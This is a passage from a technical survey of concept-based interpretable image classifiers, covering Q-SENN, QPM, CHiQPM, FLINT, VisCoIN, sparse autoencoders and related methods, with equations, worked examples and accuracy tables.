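With fixed weights, a concept can no longer count more in some images than in others. For example, no fixed pair of weights can produce |x₁ − x₂| from the concepts x₁ and x₂, so the encoder would have to supply it as a concept. Fixed weights therefore shift work from the relevance network to the encoder. The Hannover models use an entire image network as the encoder, such as the 50-layer ResNet-50. The reviewer who objected that SENN only moves the opaque part of the calculation could make the same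 objection here, since that part is now entirely in the concepts. Contributions can also still change sharply after a small change to the image, because fixed weights don't keep the activations steady.

### How Q-SENN reduces a network to five concepts per class

Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, describe their model as a SENN with constant, sparse and quantized weights ("quantized" means that the weights can take only a few values). They build it as follows:

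1. Train an ordinary, or dense, network, in which every feature has a weight for every class. ResNet-50 ends in 2,048 feature maps, each a grid showing where in the image one feature responds. The average over the grid is the feature's activation.
2. Select 50 of the 2,048 features. These become the concepts.
3. Fit a linear layer from the concepts to the classes with glm-saga, an algorithm that favours solutions with many zero weights.
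4. Reduce every weight to −α, 0 or α, keeping five nonzero weights per class on average.
5. Train the network further with these weights fixed, so that the concepts adapt to them.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, for four rounds in total.

The earlier SLDD-Model (sparse low-dimensional decision model), from *Take 5* (2023), goes through this process once and skips step 4, so its weights can have any size.

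The choice of five comes from an estimate in psychology that people can keep seven items in mind, plus or minus two. Setting the number of concepts to 50 keeps it below the number of classes, so classes have to share concepts. With 1,000 assignments for the birds, each concept is assigned to 20 species on average.

In step 1, a diversity loss encourages the features that matter for a prediction to respond to different parts of the image:

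L_div = −Σₚ max_d (g_d S_d(p))

S_d(p) is the share of feature d's response at position p, calculated with a softmax so the shares add up to 1. The factor g_d is larger for features that are strongly active and have a large weight for the predicted class. Suppose two features both have g = 0.7 and each responds at a single position. If they respond at the same position, the loss is −0.7. If they respond at different positions, it is −1.4, which is better.

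Step 4 sorts the weights by absolute value and keeps the n largest. The threshold ε is the smallest absolute value that survives, and α is the average absolute value of the surviving weights. For example, take the weights

(0.9, 0.5, 0.1, −0.7, 0.05, −0.02)

and keep three. The largest absolute values are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, so ε = 0.5 and α = (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5)/3 = 0.7. The result is

(0.7, 0.7, 0, −0.7, 0, 0)

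Q-SENN applies one threshold to the whole table of weights, so some classes end up with more than five concepts and others with fewer.

Equal weights make it harder for a concept to become a detector for one class. If two species both have a weight of α for a concept, raising its activation raises both scores equally, so the concept can't separate them. Training therefore pushes the concept towards something the species share, and the network has to use other concepts to tell them apart. A weight of −α makes a concept count against a class, as a cat-like feature might for a dog breed.

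### Accuracy and the misleading-background test

The table gives accuracy in per cent with ResNet-50. The second row is for a sparse layer fitted to an ordinary network without selecting 50 features or training the network further.

| Model | CUB-200 | ImageNet | Birds on misleading backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 86.7 | 76.1 | 39.4 |
| Sparse layer only | 77.7 | 58.0 | 36.0 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 82.2 | – | 36.9 |
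| SLDD-Model | 85.7 | 72.7 | 64.1 |
| Q-SENN | 85.9 | 74.3 | 67.3 |

Q-SENN loses 0.8 points of accuracy on the bird dataset and 1.8 on ImageNet compared with the dense network. The sparse layer alone loses 9 and 18 points, respectively. Letting the concepts adapt to the few weights they have recovers most of that loss.

The last column uses TravelingBirds, a version of CUB-200 that Koh and colleagues made by replacing the backgrounds. Each species always appears in front of the same kind of scene in the training images, but the kind of scene is random in the test images. A network that has learned to recognise a species by its scene will do badly, and the dense network's accuracy drops to 39.4%.

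Norrenbrock and colleagues attribute Q-SENN's better result to classes sharing concepts. A concept used for 20 species gains little from a background that goes with only one of them, and each new round can drop assignments that depended on such a background. Their tests support the second part of this explanation, because accuracy on TravelingBirds fell from 67.3% to 63.9% when they fitted the weights only once. Accuracy was higher, at 70.0%, without equal weights.

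The benefit also depends heavily on the backbone. With DenseNet-121, another image network, Q-SENN raised accuracy on TravelingBirds from 45.1% to 59.6%. With Inception-v3, accuracy rose only from 47.9% to 50.5%, slightly below the SLDD-Model's 51.9%. Even the best of these results, 67.3%, is almost 19 points below Q-SENN's accuracy on the original photographs, so misleading backgrounds still cause many errors.

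### Measuring diversity and dependence on one concept

To measure diversity, Norrenbrock and colleagues take the five concepts with the highest weights for the predicted class and compute

diversity@5 = (1/5) Σₚ max(S₁(p), …, S₅(p))

The score is 20% if all five features respond at the same position and 100% if each responds at a different one. On CUB-200, the dense network scores 51.6%, the SLDD-Model 67.2% and Q-SENN 78.1%.

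The other measure, the dependence γ, is the largest contribution's share of the total, ignoring signs and averaged over images. If the five contributions to a prediction are 1.2, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, they add up to 3.0, so the largest one's share is 40%. A high γ suggests that one concept is detecting the class almost by itself. On CUB-200, γ is 46.9% for the SLDD-Model and 30.0% for Q-SENN. The dense network's γ is lower still, at 10.4%, but only because it spreads each prediction over 2,048 features.

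In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) found flaws in both measures. The softmax in diversity@5 makes the score depend on the scale of the feature maps. PIP-Net scores only 20.5%, close to the worst possible value, although its features respond to very small areas. When they first divided each map by its average absolute value, PIP-Net scored 99%. They call this corrected measure SID@5. Both versions depend only on location, so they would count a concept for the colour of a wing and another for its pattern as overlapping.

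The problem with γ is that it can be at its ideal value of 20% even if a class has five concepts that each detect only that class, since each would contribute a fifth of the total. Its replacement, class independence, is calculated separately for each concept. It is 1 minus the largest share of the concept's total activation that comes from any single class. A concept that responds equally to only 20 species scores 95%. But a concept that responds equally to all 200 species scores 99.5%, although it is useless for telling them apart. A very low score is therefore a warning sign, but small differences between high scores mean little.

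### QPM: choosing concepts and assignments together

Classes in Q-SENN are still awkward to compare because their concept lists differ in length and contain negative weights, and each class has a constant added to its score. The Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM) gives every class exactly five concepts, each with a weight of 1, and no constant, so the score for a class is the sum of its five concept activations.

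QPM also replaces the step-by-step fitting of glm-saga with a single optimisation problem. Let s_d be 1 if the model keeps feature d and 0 otherwise, and let w_cd be 1 if class c uses feature d. The solver maximises

Σ_c Σ_d a_cd w_cd s_d − Σ_d Σ_d′ r_dd′ s_d s_d′ + Σ_d b_d s_d

The number a_cd is the correlation between feature d's activation and membership of class c. The number r_dd′ is high when two features correlate with the same classes, and b_d favours features that respond to a small area. The solution must keep exactly 50 features, give each class five of them, and give no two classes the same five. The problem is a quadratic programme because it multiplies pairs of unknowns.

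Suppose the solver must pick two features for one class, and b is zero. Three features have correlations of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30 with the class. The first two are near-duplicates with r = 0.3, and the third resembles neither. Picking the first two gives 1.15 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.55, since the formula counts each pair twice. Picking the first and third gives 0.90, so the solver picks that pair even though the second feature has a higher correlation with the class than the third.

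Norrenbrock and colleagues solve a slightly relaxed version of the problem, which usually takes less than four hours for the bird dataset and about 11 hours for ImageNet. Spending three days on the full version improved the objective by 0.5% but did not improve accuracy. After solving the problem, they train the network once more with the assignments fixed.

The equal weights make some comparisons simple. In a QPM trained on ImageNet, the Rottweiler and the Doberman share four concepts, and the fifth concept of each responds to the head. The shared activations cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, so the breed whose head concept is more active gets the higher score. The model should therefore have trouble when the head is out of view, and it did classify one such photograph of a Doberman as a Rottweiler.

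The builder can also change what b rewards. On TravelingBirds images that still show the whole background, QPM reached 64.7% and Q-SENN reached 67.0%. When Norrenbrock and colleagues used b to favour features that respond near the centre of the image, QPM's score rose to 68.9%, and its score on the ordinary birds fell by only half a point. This works because the builder knows where the birds usually are in the images.

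QPM cannot count a concept against a class. If every species but one had a black beak, the simplest solution would be to give that one species a negative weight for black beaks. QPM might instead have to include black beaks among the five concepts it assigns to every other species.

### CHiQPM: similar classes, hierarchies and sets of answers

In QPM, few pairs of classes differ in a single concept, as the Rottweiler and the Doberman do. On CUB-200, only about 0.13% of pairs do. *CHiQPM* (Calibrated Hierarchical QPM; Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) adds a constraint that creates more of them. For the 200 species, it requires at least 100 pairs to share four of their five concepts, and it chooses them from the pairs that are most similar in the dense network.

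The constraint creates a new problem in training when two species share four of their five concepts, because the classification loss then acts almost entirely on the fifth. In one example with typical activations, the gradient on that concept was about 4,000 times as large as on the shared ones. Training then pushes the fifth concept to respond to anything that distinguishes the species, rather than to one recognisable difference. CHiQPM therefore adds a loss that raises the average activation of the correct class's five concepts relative to the other 45. This left accuracy unchanged at 85.3% and reduced the share of active concepts per image from 39.9% to 22.3%.

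With fewer active concepts, CHiQPM can arrange its explanation as a hierarchy. It sorts the predicted class's concepts by their activation in the image. The top level contains every class that shares the strongest concept, the next level every class that shares the two strongest, and so on down to the predicted class itself. For a photograph of a Bronzed Cowbird whose red eye is hard to see, a version with three concepts per class found two concepts typical of black birds but hardly any activation for the eye. The second level contained five species of black bird, including the right one.

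The table shows how the levels work on the CUB-200 test images, with five concepts per species.

| Strongest concepts in common | Average number of species | Correct species included (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2 | 96.5 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 93.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 91.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 89.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 85.3 |

CHiQPM chooses a suitable level for each image using conformal prediction, a method for producing sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate. In the simplest version, each class gets a score equal to minus the total activation of the concepts at the top of the hierarchy that it shares with the predicted class. If the three strongest activations are 3.0, 2.0 and 0.5, a class that shares only the first scores −3.0 and a class that shares the first two scores −5.0. The builder computes the score of the correct class for each image in a calibration set and finds the threshold that 90% of these scores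 are at or below. For a new image, the model returns every class that scores at or below the threshold. With a threshold of −4.0, it would return the class that scores −5.0 but not the one that scores −3.0. The final version also considers the next concept of each class after it leaves the shared path, and limits how far up the hierarchy a set can reach.

For a 90% guarantee on the birds, CHiQPM's sets contain 1.73 species on average, compared with 1.32 for THR, a standard method that returns every class whose probability is high enough. For a 95% guarantee, the averages are 9.05 and 2.41. The species in CHiQPM's larger sets look more alike, which may make the sets more useful to an expert who makes the final choice.

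The guarantee applies to the average over all images, so the error rate can be higher for difficult species. It also assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images. It depends only on the calibration, so it would hold even if people couldn't interpret the concepts.

### How the four models compare

The next table compares the models under the same conditions. The bird images used for this comparison are smaller and cropped to the bird, which is why Q-SENN's accuracy on CUB-200 is lower than in the first table. The last four columns are for CUB-200, and all values are percentages.

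| Model | CUB-200 | Cars | ImageNet | SID@5 | Class independence | Contrastiveness | Structural grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 | 57.7 | 98.0 | 74.4 | 34.0 |
| SLDD-Model | 84.5 | 91.1 | 72.7 | 88.2 | 96.2 | 87.2 | 29.2 |
| Q-SENN | 84.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 | 93.3 | 95.5 | 93.0 | 23.4 |
| QPM | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 | 90.1 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 47.9 |
| CHiQPM | 85.3 | 91.9 | 75.3 | 88.1 | 94.1 | 99.9 | 75.0 |

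Contrastiveness measures how clearly a concept is either on or off. It is 1 minus the overlap between two bell curves fitted to the concept's activations. CHiQPM's near-perfect score comes largely from setting negative activations to zero.

Structural grounding measures whether the model gives similar lists of concepts to the species in each of the 25 pairs that are most alike according to human annotations. Two different classes in QPM or CHiQPM can share at most four of their five concepts, so the highest possible score is a little above 80%. CHiQPM comes close to this maximum, partly because its constraint forces similar classes to share concepts.

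On ImageNet, CHiQPM does worse on SID@5 (42.9%) than QPM (64.1%) and Q-SENN (82.0%). Giving the diversity loss 12 times its default weight raised CHiQPM's SID@5 to 77.0% and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the default is probably a poor choice for ImageNet.

The same kind of layer also works on a frozen pretrained network. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) combines it with DINOv2, a large image network trained without labels, and gets higher accuracy than a linear probe. But the model also has a small trainable network between DINOv2 and the concepts, which the linear probe lacks, so the comparison doesn't show that the five-concept layer itself improves accuracy.

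### Are the concepts in a short list understandable?

The Hannover group often treats compactness, meaning few concepts in total and few per class, as a measure of interpretability. A short list is easier to read than a long one, but a list of five unknown concepts explains very little. The psychological limit of about seven items applies only to items a person already understands.

Judging explanations by how few concepts they use per class can favour the worse one. With a newer set of pretrained weights for ResNet-50, Norrenbrock and colleagues needed only 1.1 features per class to reach 66% accuracy on ImageNet. With an older set, they needed 4.7 and reached 58%. But the features from the newer weights already detect individual classes, so the explanation merely restates the prediction. This is why the group also limits the total number of concepts and builds its models on the older weights.

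Making the weights simpler can also make the concepts less recognisable. The Q-SENN experiments included an alignment score based on the human annotations of CUB-200. It compares a concept's average activation in photographs with and without an attribute, such as a red wing, and divides the difference by the concept's overall average. Each concept gets the score of its best-matching attribute. Reducing the weights to −α, 0 and α lowered the average score from 3.1 to 2.2, even though it improved both diversity@5 and γ. The annotations don't cover everything a person could recognise, but they are the most direct evidence available here, and they point the other way from compactness. (The group also used CLIP, a network that compares images with text, to suggest names for Q-SENN's concepts.)

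In QPM, longer lists scored better on several of the group's own measures. Using ten concepts per class instead of five raised accuracy on CUB-200 from 85.1% to 85.7%, SID@5 from 90.1% to 95.8% and structural grounding from 47.9% to 52.3%. Structural grounding is weak evidence that a person can understand a concept, because it depends only on which classes have similar lists. For example, two sparrow species could correctly share four concepts that nobody can put into words.

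One QPM concept separates the Bronzed Cowbird from the similar Shiny Cowbird by the Bronzed Cowbird's red eye. In photographs of these two species, the concept's activation was higher when annotators had marked a red eye, by almost four times its average. Across all 200 species, this relationship largely disappeared, because the concept also responds to other things in less similar birds. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that such a concept may have one meaning among similar classes and several meanings overall. If so, "red eye" explains well how the model chooses between the two cowbirds, but it is a misleading name for the concept in general.

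Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) later found the same problem on a larger scale in *MonoQPM*, where they trained QPMs on a combined dataset of birds and cars. A concept used for both almost certainly has more than one meaning. Their method records which units inside the network are on or off whenever a concept is active, groups the images by this pattern, and turns each group into a separate concept. It split every shared concept into bird concepts and car concepts, without any labels distinguishing birds from cars.

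Combining birds and cars in one dataset makes mixed concepts likely, but the researchers also found them on ordinary datasets and in every architecture they tested. On ImageNet, they split the concepts of a trained QPM and used a standard conformal method to guarantee 88% coverage. The prediction sets shrank to 66% of their former size, so the original concepts must have been raising the scores of classes that did not fit the image. The smaller sets show that the split concepts are more specific, but people might still find them hard to recognise. The group has not tested Q-SENN's or CHiQPM's explanations on people, and lists such studies as future work for both.

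Compactness may be part of the cause. With 50 concepts and five per class, each concept has to be used for about 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and those classes may not share any single visible property. For example, one QPM concept for the neck of a Black and Tan Coonhound is also used for pandas or bears. Adding concepts would mean that each is used for fewer classes, but it would also make them more specific to individual classes, and the time needed to solve the quadratic programme rises steeply with the number of concepts.

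## Taking concepts from a pretrained model and combining them with named concepts

The Hannover group retrains an image network to reduce its features to a short list. It takes less computation to leave a trained network unchanged and extract concepts from its existing features. A network that recognises 200 bird species must contain some information about beaks and wings, so a small extra network may be enough to turn that information into concepts.

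### FLINT: concepts from the hidden layers

*A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) uses two networks, a predictor and an interpreter. The predictor is an ordinary classifier. The interpreter passes the outputs of one or two of the predictor's later layers through a small network to get 24 to 36 non-negative concept activations, then multiplies these by fixed weights to get its own class scores. In the main version, called FLINT, the two networks train together. In another version, the predictor is already trained and stays fixed.

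The interpreter's loss has three parts. One rewards agreement with the predictor, and another rewards concepts from which a decoder can rebuild the image, as in SENN. The third uses entropy, which measures how evenly a set of activations v is spread:

E(v) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

Training lowers the entropy of each image's concept activations, so that few concepts are active, and raises the entropy of the average activations over a batch, so that different images use different concepts. With three concepts, the activations (5, 0, 0) have an entropy of 0.08, while (5, 5, 5) has the maximum of 1.10. The ideal result is a batch such as (5, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5), where each image has low entropy and the average activations have the maximum. Parekh and colleagues intended the higher batch entropy to discourage concepts that serve only one class, but it cannot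 rule them out, because these three images could belong to three different classes.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows how often the interpreter and the predictor choose the same class.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | SENN | FLINT predictor | FLINT interpreter | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9 | 98.4 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90.4 | 84.2 | 90.5 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
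| CIFAR-10 | 84.7 | 77.8 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 93.2 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 85.3 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 90.8 |

Training alongside an interpreter barely reduces the predictor's accuracy. But on QuickDraw the two networks, though almost equally accurate, disagree on 9% of the sketches, and for those the concepts explain an answer that the predictor didn't give. Sarkar and colleagues' two-route model has the same weakness. Parekh and colleagues suggest the simple remedy of discarding the predictor's last layers and using the interpreter's output instead. Judging by the table, this would reduce accuracy by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on FashionMNIST compared with an ordinary network.

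FLINT also divides each contribution by the largest absolute contribution to the same prediction before showing it, so the top concept always gets a relevance of 1 or −1. Contributions of 2 and 1 therefore look the same as contributions of 0.02 and 0.01, and users need the original numbers to know how much evidence there was.

### VisCoIN: redrawing the image with more of a concept

FLINT shows what a concept means by altering an image until the concept is as active as possible. On large photographs, this tends to produce repeated patterns that are hard to make out. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024) replaces FLINT's decoder with a pretrained image generator, a network that generates realistic pictures from a list of numbers called a latent vector.

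Their model, VisCoIN, keeps both the classifier and the generator G frozen. It trains a small network that extracts concepts from the classifier's hidden layers, a linear layer that predicts the class from them, and a "concept translator" Ω that turns the concepts into a latent vector. The rebuilt image is

x̃ = G(Ω(h(x)))

The reconstruction loss compares the original and rebuilt images pixel by pixel and by perceptual distance, the difference between the features a trained network computes from them. It also penalises a rebuilt image that the frozen classifier puts in a different class from the original.

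To see what a concept does, the user multiplies its activation by up to 3 or 4, keeps the others unchanged and has the generator redraw the image. Raising one concept for a Bronzed Cowbird enlarges the bird's red eye. Raising another in a portrait produces both a squint and a beard. The user can't tell from the image whether the concept mixes the two features or the generator tends to draw them together.

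With 256 concepts, VisCoIN classified 79.4% of the CUB-200 birds correctly, compared with 77.2% for FLINT and 80.6% for the frozen classifier. On images of 196 car models, VisCoIN scored 79.9%, FLINT 76.0% and the frozen classifier 82.3%. On the birds, FLINT's reconstructions had lower pixel error (0.113 against 0.161), but VisCoIN's were closer to the originals in perceptual distance (0.545 against 0.712). A generator fills in plausible detail, so a realistic reconstruction may still differ from the bird in the photograph.

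Parekh and colleagues also set every concept with a relevance above 0.1 to zero, redrew the image and classified it again. On the birds, the probability of the predicted class typically fell by 0.25 for VisCoIN, by 0.03 when they removed the same number of random concepts, and by less than 0.01 for FLINT. These results depend on the decoder as well as the concepts. If FLINT's rebuilt birds are already too blurred to recognise, removing a concept can't lower the probability much further. On portraits, where the task is only to tell young faces from old ones, the drops for the two models were almost the same (0.27 and 0.25).

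### Sparse autoencoders

FLINT and VisCoIN learn a new set of concepts for each classification task. A sparse autoencoder learns concepts from a network's internal activations alone, and a builder can then use them for many different tasks.

Let a be the list of d numbers that the pretrained network computes for one input. The autoencoder calculates

z = ReLU(W_E a) and â = W_D z

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z holds the concept activations, and it is much longer than a. Each column of W_D is the dictionary vector of one concept, so â is a sum of dictionary vectors, each multiplied by its concept's activation. Training minimises

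‖â − a‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty.

It helps to have more concepts than dimensions. For example, suppose a has two entries and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild a = (1.2, 1.6) exactly from the first two vectors, with activations of 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with an activation of 2. The activations sum to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty is lower with the single concept. If inputs often point in that direction, it is worth having a separate concept for it.

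As in SENN, the autoencoder can lower the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging the decoder's weights. Builders usually prevent this by limiting the length of the dictionary vectors or including that length in the penalty. Doubling a and z multiplies the reconstruction error by four but the penalty only by two, so the same λ would have different effects on networks where a has a different scale. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies a sparse autoencoder to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, therefore first rescales a so that its average squared length equals its number of dimensions.

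So far this only describes what happens inside the network. To make predictions, the builder adds a linear classifier with scores Wz and trains W on task labels, usually with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. The contributions add up to this new classifier's scores, apart from any constant for each class. They don't explain the original network's output, which it computes from a instead of z.

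### Discover first, name afterwards

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, built such a classifier on CLIP, the network that compares images with text. Their method, DN-CBM, has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image features for CC3M, a collection of about three million web images. This step uses no labels.
2. Name each concept. CLIP turns every word in a list of the 20,000 most frequent English words into a vector, and the concept gets the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to its dictionary vector.
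3. Freeze the concepts and train a sparse linear classifier for each new dataset.

The table compares its accuracy with that of a linear probe on CLIP's features and that of CDM, an earlier method that starts from a list of concept words chosen for the task. The first three result columns use a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, and the last three use a vision transformer (ViT) version.

| Dataset | Probe, ResNet | CDM, ResNet | DN-CBM, ResNet | Probe, ViT | CDM, ViT | DN-CBM, ViT |
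|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.3 | 72.2 | 72.9 | 80.2 | 79.3 | 79.5 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 53.4 | 52.7 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 52.6 | 55.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7 | 86.5 | 87.6 | 96.2 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.3 | 67.6 | 67.5 | 83.1 | 80.5 | 82.1 |

One set of concepts per network, learned from unrelated images, scores within about a point of the probe in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is CIFAR-100 with the ResNet, where it scores 2.8 points lower. Rao and colleagues think the method does best on Places365 because scenes contain many whole objects, which their concepts probably cover better than animal body parts. To make fine distinctions, they suggest much larger dictionaries, with hundreds of thousands or millions of concepts.

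Names make the concepts easier to edit. Rao and colleagues trained a version with five concepts per class to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using training images in which landbirds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water. In the test images, either kind of bird could appear on either background. Keeping only the concepts related to birds raised overall accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy for waterbirds on land from 57.5% to 71.3%. Removing those concepts instead lowered overall accuracy to 60.8%. The edit works only if the names are right, since a background concept with a bird's name would stay in the model.

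S2COPE, a method from June 2026, uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, to propose concepts from unlabelled images. Every concept therefore has a name from the start, but the classifier may not be able to detect what the name describes. Rao and colleagues raise this objection to earlier methods that ask a language model for concepts, because some of the proposed concepts aren't visible properties. This should be less of a problem when the proposals are based on images. But a method that starts with words can find only concepts that a person or model can put into words, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find a useful texture that has no English name.

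### Using only a few concepts for each image

A large dictionary doesn't help a reader if every prediction uses all of it. The most recent method for limiting how many concepts are used is *AnyBottle*, which orders the concepts so that the list can be cut short. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) had already tried a simpler method in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, switching off most concepts separately for each image.

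Their model, UCBM, gets its concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation. Like a sparse autoencoder, this method writes each list of network activations as a weighted sum of dictionary vectors, but it allows no negative numbers in either the weights or the vectors, and it has no encoder network. For a new image, UCBM computes the cosine similarity between the network's activations and each concept vector, normalises it to get sⱼ, and passes the result through a gate:

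πⱼ = max(0, sⱼ − oⱼ)

The offset oⱼ is a threshold that the model learns for each concept, and the concept is off below it. A penalty on π keeps most concepts off, and the class scores are a sparse linear function of the rest. Schrodi and colleagues found that the classifier relied too heavily on single concepts, so they switched off a random 20% of the concepts at each training step.

| Dataset | Original network | UCBM without gate | UCBM | Concepts available | Concepts used per image |
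|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.9 | 79.6 | 79.0 | 3,000 | 21 |
| CUB-200 | 76.7 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 200 | 81 |
| Places365 | 53.7 | 51.9 | 50.9 | 1,825 | 51 |

On ImageNet, the gate (together with the random switching-off) reduces the number of concepts per image from nearly all 3,000 to 21, with a loss of only 0.6 points. A sparse classifier alone doesn't achieve this, because each class ignores most concepts but different classes ignore different ones. Label-free CBM, a method that starts from a list of words, uses 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts for a typical ImageNet image. The results on birds are less encouraging, because an explanation with 81 concepts is hard to read even if most have little weight, and the Hannover models use about five per class.

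People usually see only the largest contributions, which can be misleading. In one example, a UCBM classified an electric ray as a stingray, with scores of 1.65 and 1.97. Schrodi and colleagues had labelled the concepts by hand, and these were the five largest contributions to each class:

| Concept | Contribution to "stingray" | Contribution to "electric ray" |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or green dots | 1.77 | 0.59 |
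| Blue dotted ray skin | 1.67 | 0.89 |
| Dotted ray skin | −0.93 | 0.62 |
| Green | −0.36 | not in the top five |
| Sand | not in the top five | 0.23 |
| Meadow | not in the top five | −0.18 |
| No label | −0.20 | not in the top five |
| Total | 1.94 | 2.15 |

By these totals, the model should have chosen "electric ray", the right answer. The totals leave out smaller contributions and the constant for each class. The displayed numbers also use the similarity sⱼ, while the classifier uses πⱼ, which is sⱼ minus the offset. Multiplying the weights by πⱼ instead would make the contributions and the class constant add up exactly to the score.

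Schrodi and colleagues gave such errors to GPT-4o, a vision-language model, and asked it to suggest new weights. The new weights corrected the errors, but the changes were often so large that other images were misclassified, so the researchers searched for smaller changes in the same direction. They did this for only ten classes because someone first had to label all the concepts, which they call the main limitation of their method.

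### Adding learned concepts to labelled ones

When some concept labels exist, a model can use them and learn further concepts for whatever they leave out. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, do this by combining a concept bottleneck model with M-SENN. The combined model, CBM-AUC, computes

f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) over labelled concepts + Σ θⱼ(x)hⱼ(x) over unlabelled concepts

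Both groups of concepts train together. SENN's stability penalty applies to all the concepts, and an extra loss matches the first group to its human labels. On the bird images, the model keeps the second group sparse by setting the lower half of that group's activations to zero.

As in M-SENN, the stability penalty uses derivatives for the backbone's features, u, instead of for pixels. By the chain rule, SENN's original penalty is

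‖(∇ᵤf − θᵀJᵤʰ) Jₓᵘ‖

Sawada and Nakamura penalise only the part in brackets. This shrinks the encoder's Jacobian to 1.4% of its former size for the birds and to less than 0.1% for driving scenes. If that part is zero, the original penalty is zero too. But training never gets it exactly to zero, and Jₓᵘ can magnify what remains if the backbone's features change sharply with the pixels.

The next table gives results for CUB-200. Concept error is each model's error in predicting the 112 human labels. For M-SENN, a linear probe predicts these labels from the concepts.

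| Model | Labelled concepts | Unlabelled concepts | Classification error (%) | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 112 | 0 | 19.9 | 0.031 |
| M-SENN | 0 | 256 | 19.1 | 0.053 |
| CBM-AUC | 112 | 16 | 18.3 | 0.028 |
| CBM-AUC | 112 | 144 | 17.7 | 0.028 |

Most of the improvement appears with sixteen extra concepts, and the further gain from 144 is small compared with the variation between training runs. It isn't certain that the extra concepts cause the improvement, because CBM-AUC also has a relevance network, which the ordinary bottleneck model lacks. That network's input-dependent weights could account for part of the gain. A fairer comparison would add a relevance network to a model that uses only the 112 labelled concepts.

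The labelled concepts are as accurate as before, but the predictions may not depend on them. A model could predict wing colour perfectly and still recognise the species mainly from unlabelled concepts. Adding up the contributions of the labelled and unlabelled concepts separately for each prediction would show how much of the score comes from concepts a user can understand.

### Language models with known and discovered concepts

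Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has used the same split in a language model with 8 billion parameters. According to the company's *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the model divides its internal representation into about 33,000 known concepts learned with supervision, about 100,000 discovered concepts, and a residual that holds the rest.

If a linear layer turns this representation into scores for the next word, as in most language models, each score is also a sum of three parts. Suppose a word's score is 5.0, with 3.0 from known concepts, 1.5 from discovered concepts and 0.5 from the residual. Known concepts, the named part of the explanation, then account for 60% of the score, discovered concepts for 30% and the residual for 10%. The number of concepts of each kind doesn't determine these shares. About a quarter of Steerling-8B's concepts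 are known, but they could supply most of a prediction or very little of it. The residual needs particular attention because any information that passes through it isn't tied to a concept.

Guide Labs argues that concepts are better built in from the start, because a finished model's activations can be divided up in infinitely many ways and nothing in them shows which is correct. This is a fair objection to sparse autoencoders, which may find different concepts in another training run. It applies less to the known concepts, whose labels fix their meaning. But the 100,000 discovered concepts have no labels, and training them together with the model doesn't by itself make them unique.

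The model still seems usable with this design. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that the model scored higher on average across seven benchmarks than LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and took less computation to train. Both of those models date from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the approach could match current ones. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* also gives examples in which changing the concepts removed an unwanted concept from the model's output.

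### Choosing between joint training and a pretrained basis

Joint training can shape concepts to fit the task, but it must be repeated for every new task, and for a large language model this means retraining the whole model. Using concepts from a pretrained network requires far less training. DN-CBM needs only a new linear layer for each dataset, and Schrodi and colleagues trained each UCBM on one ordinary graphics card in at most two days.

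A pretrained basis can't supply information that the network never computed. Replacing CLIP's ResNet with the vision transformer raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 14.6 points for DN-CBM and 12.8 points for the linear probe. On that dataset, the choice of network therefore mattered much more than the 1 to 3 points lost by predicting from concepts.

A builder can find out where accuracy is lost by training three classifiers on the same data: a network trained fully for the task, a linear probe on the pretrained network, and a linear classifier on the concepts. If the probe is much less accurate than the full network, the pretrained features lack information the task needs, and a larger dictionary won't help. If the probe is accurate but the concept classifier isn't, the dictionary has lost information that the pretrained features contained. More concepts may then be enough, as they were for UCBM,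 whose accuracy rose with dictionary size.

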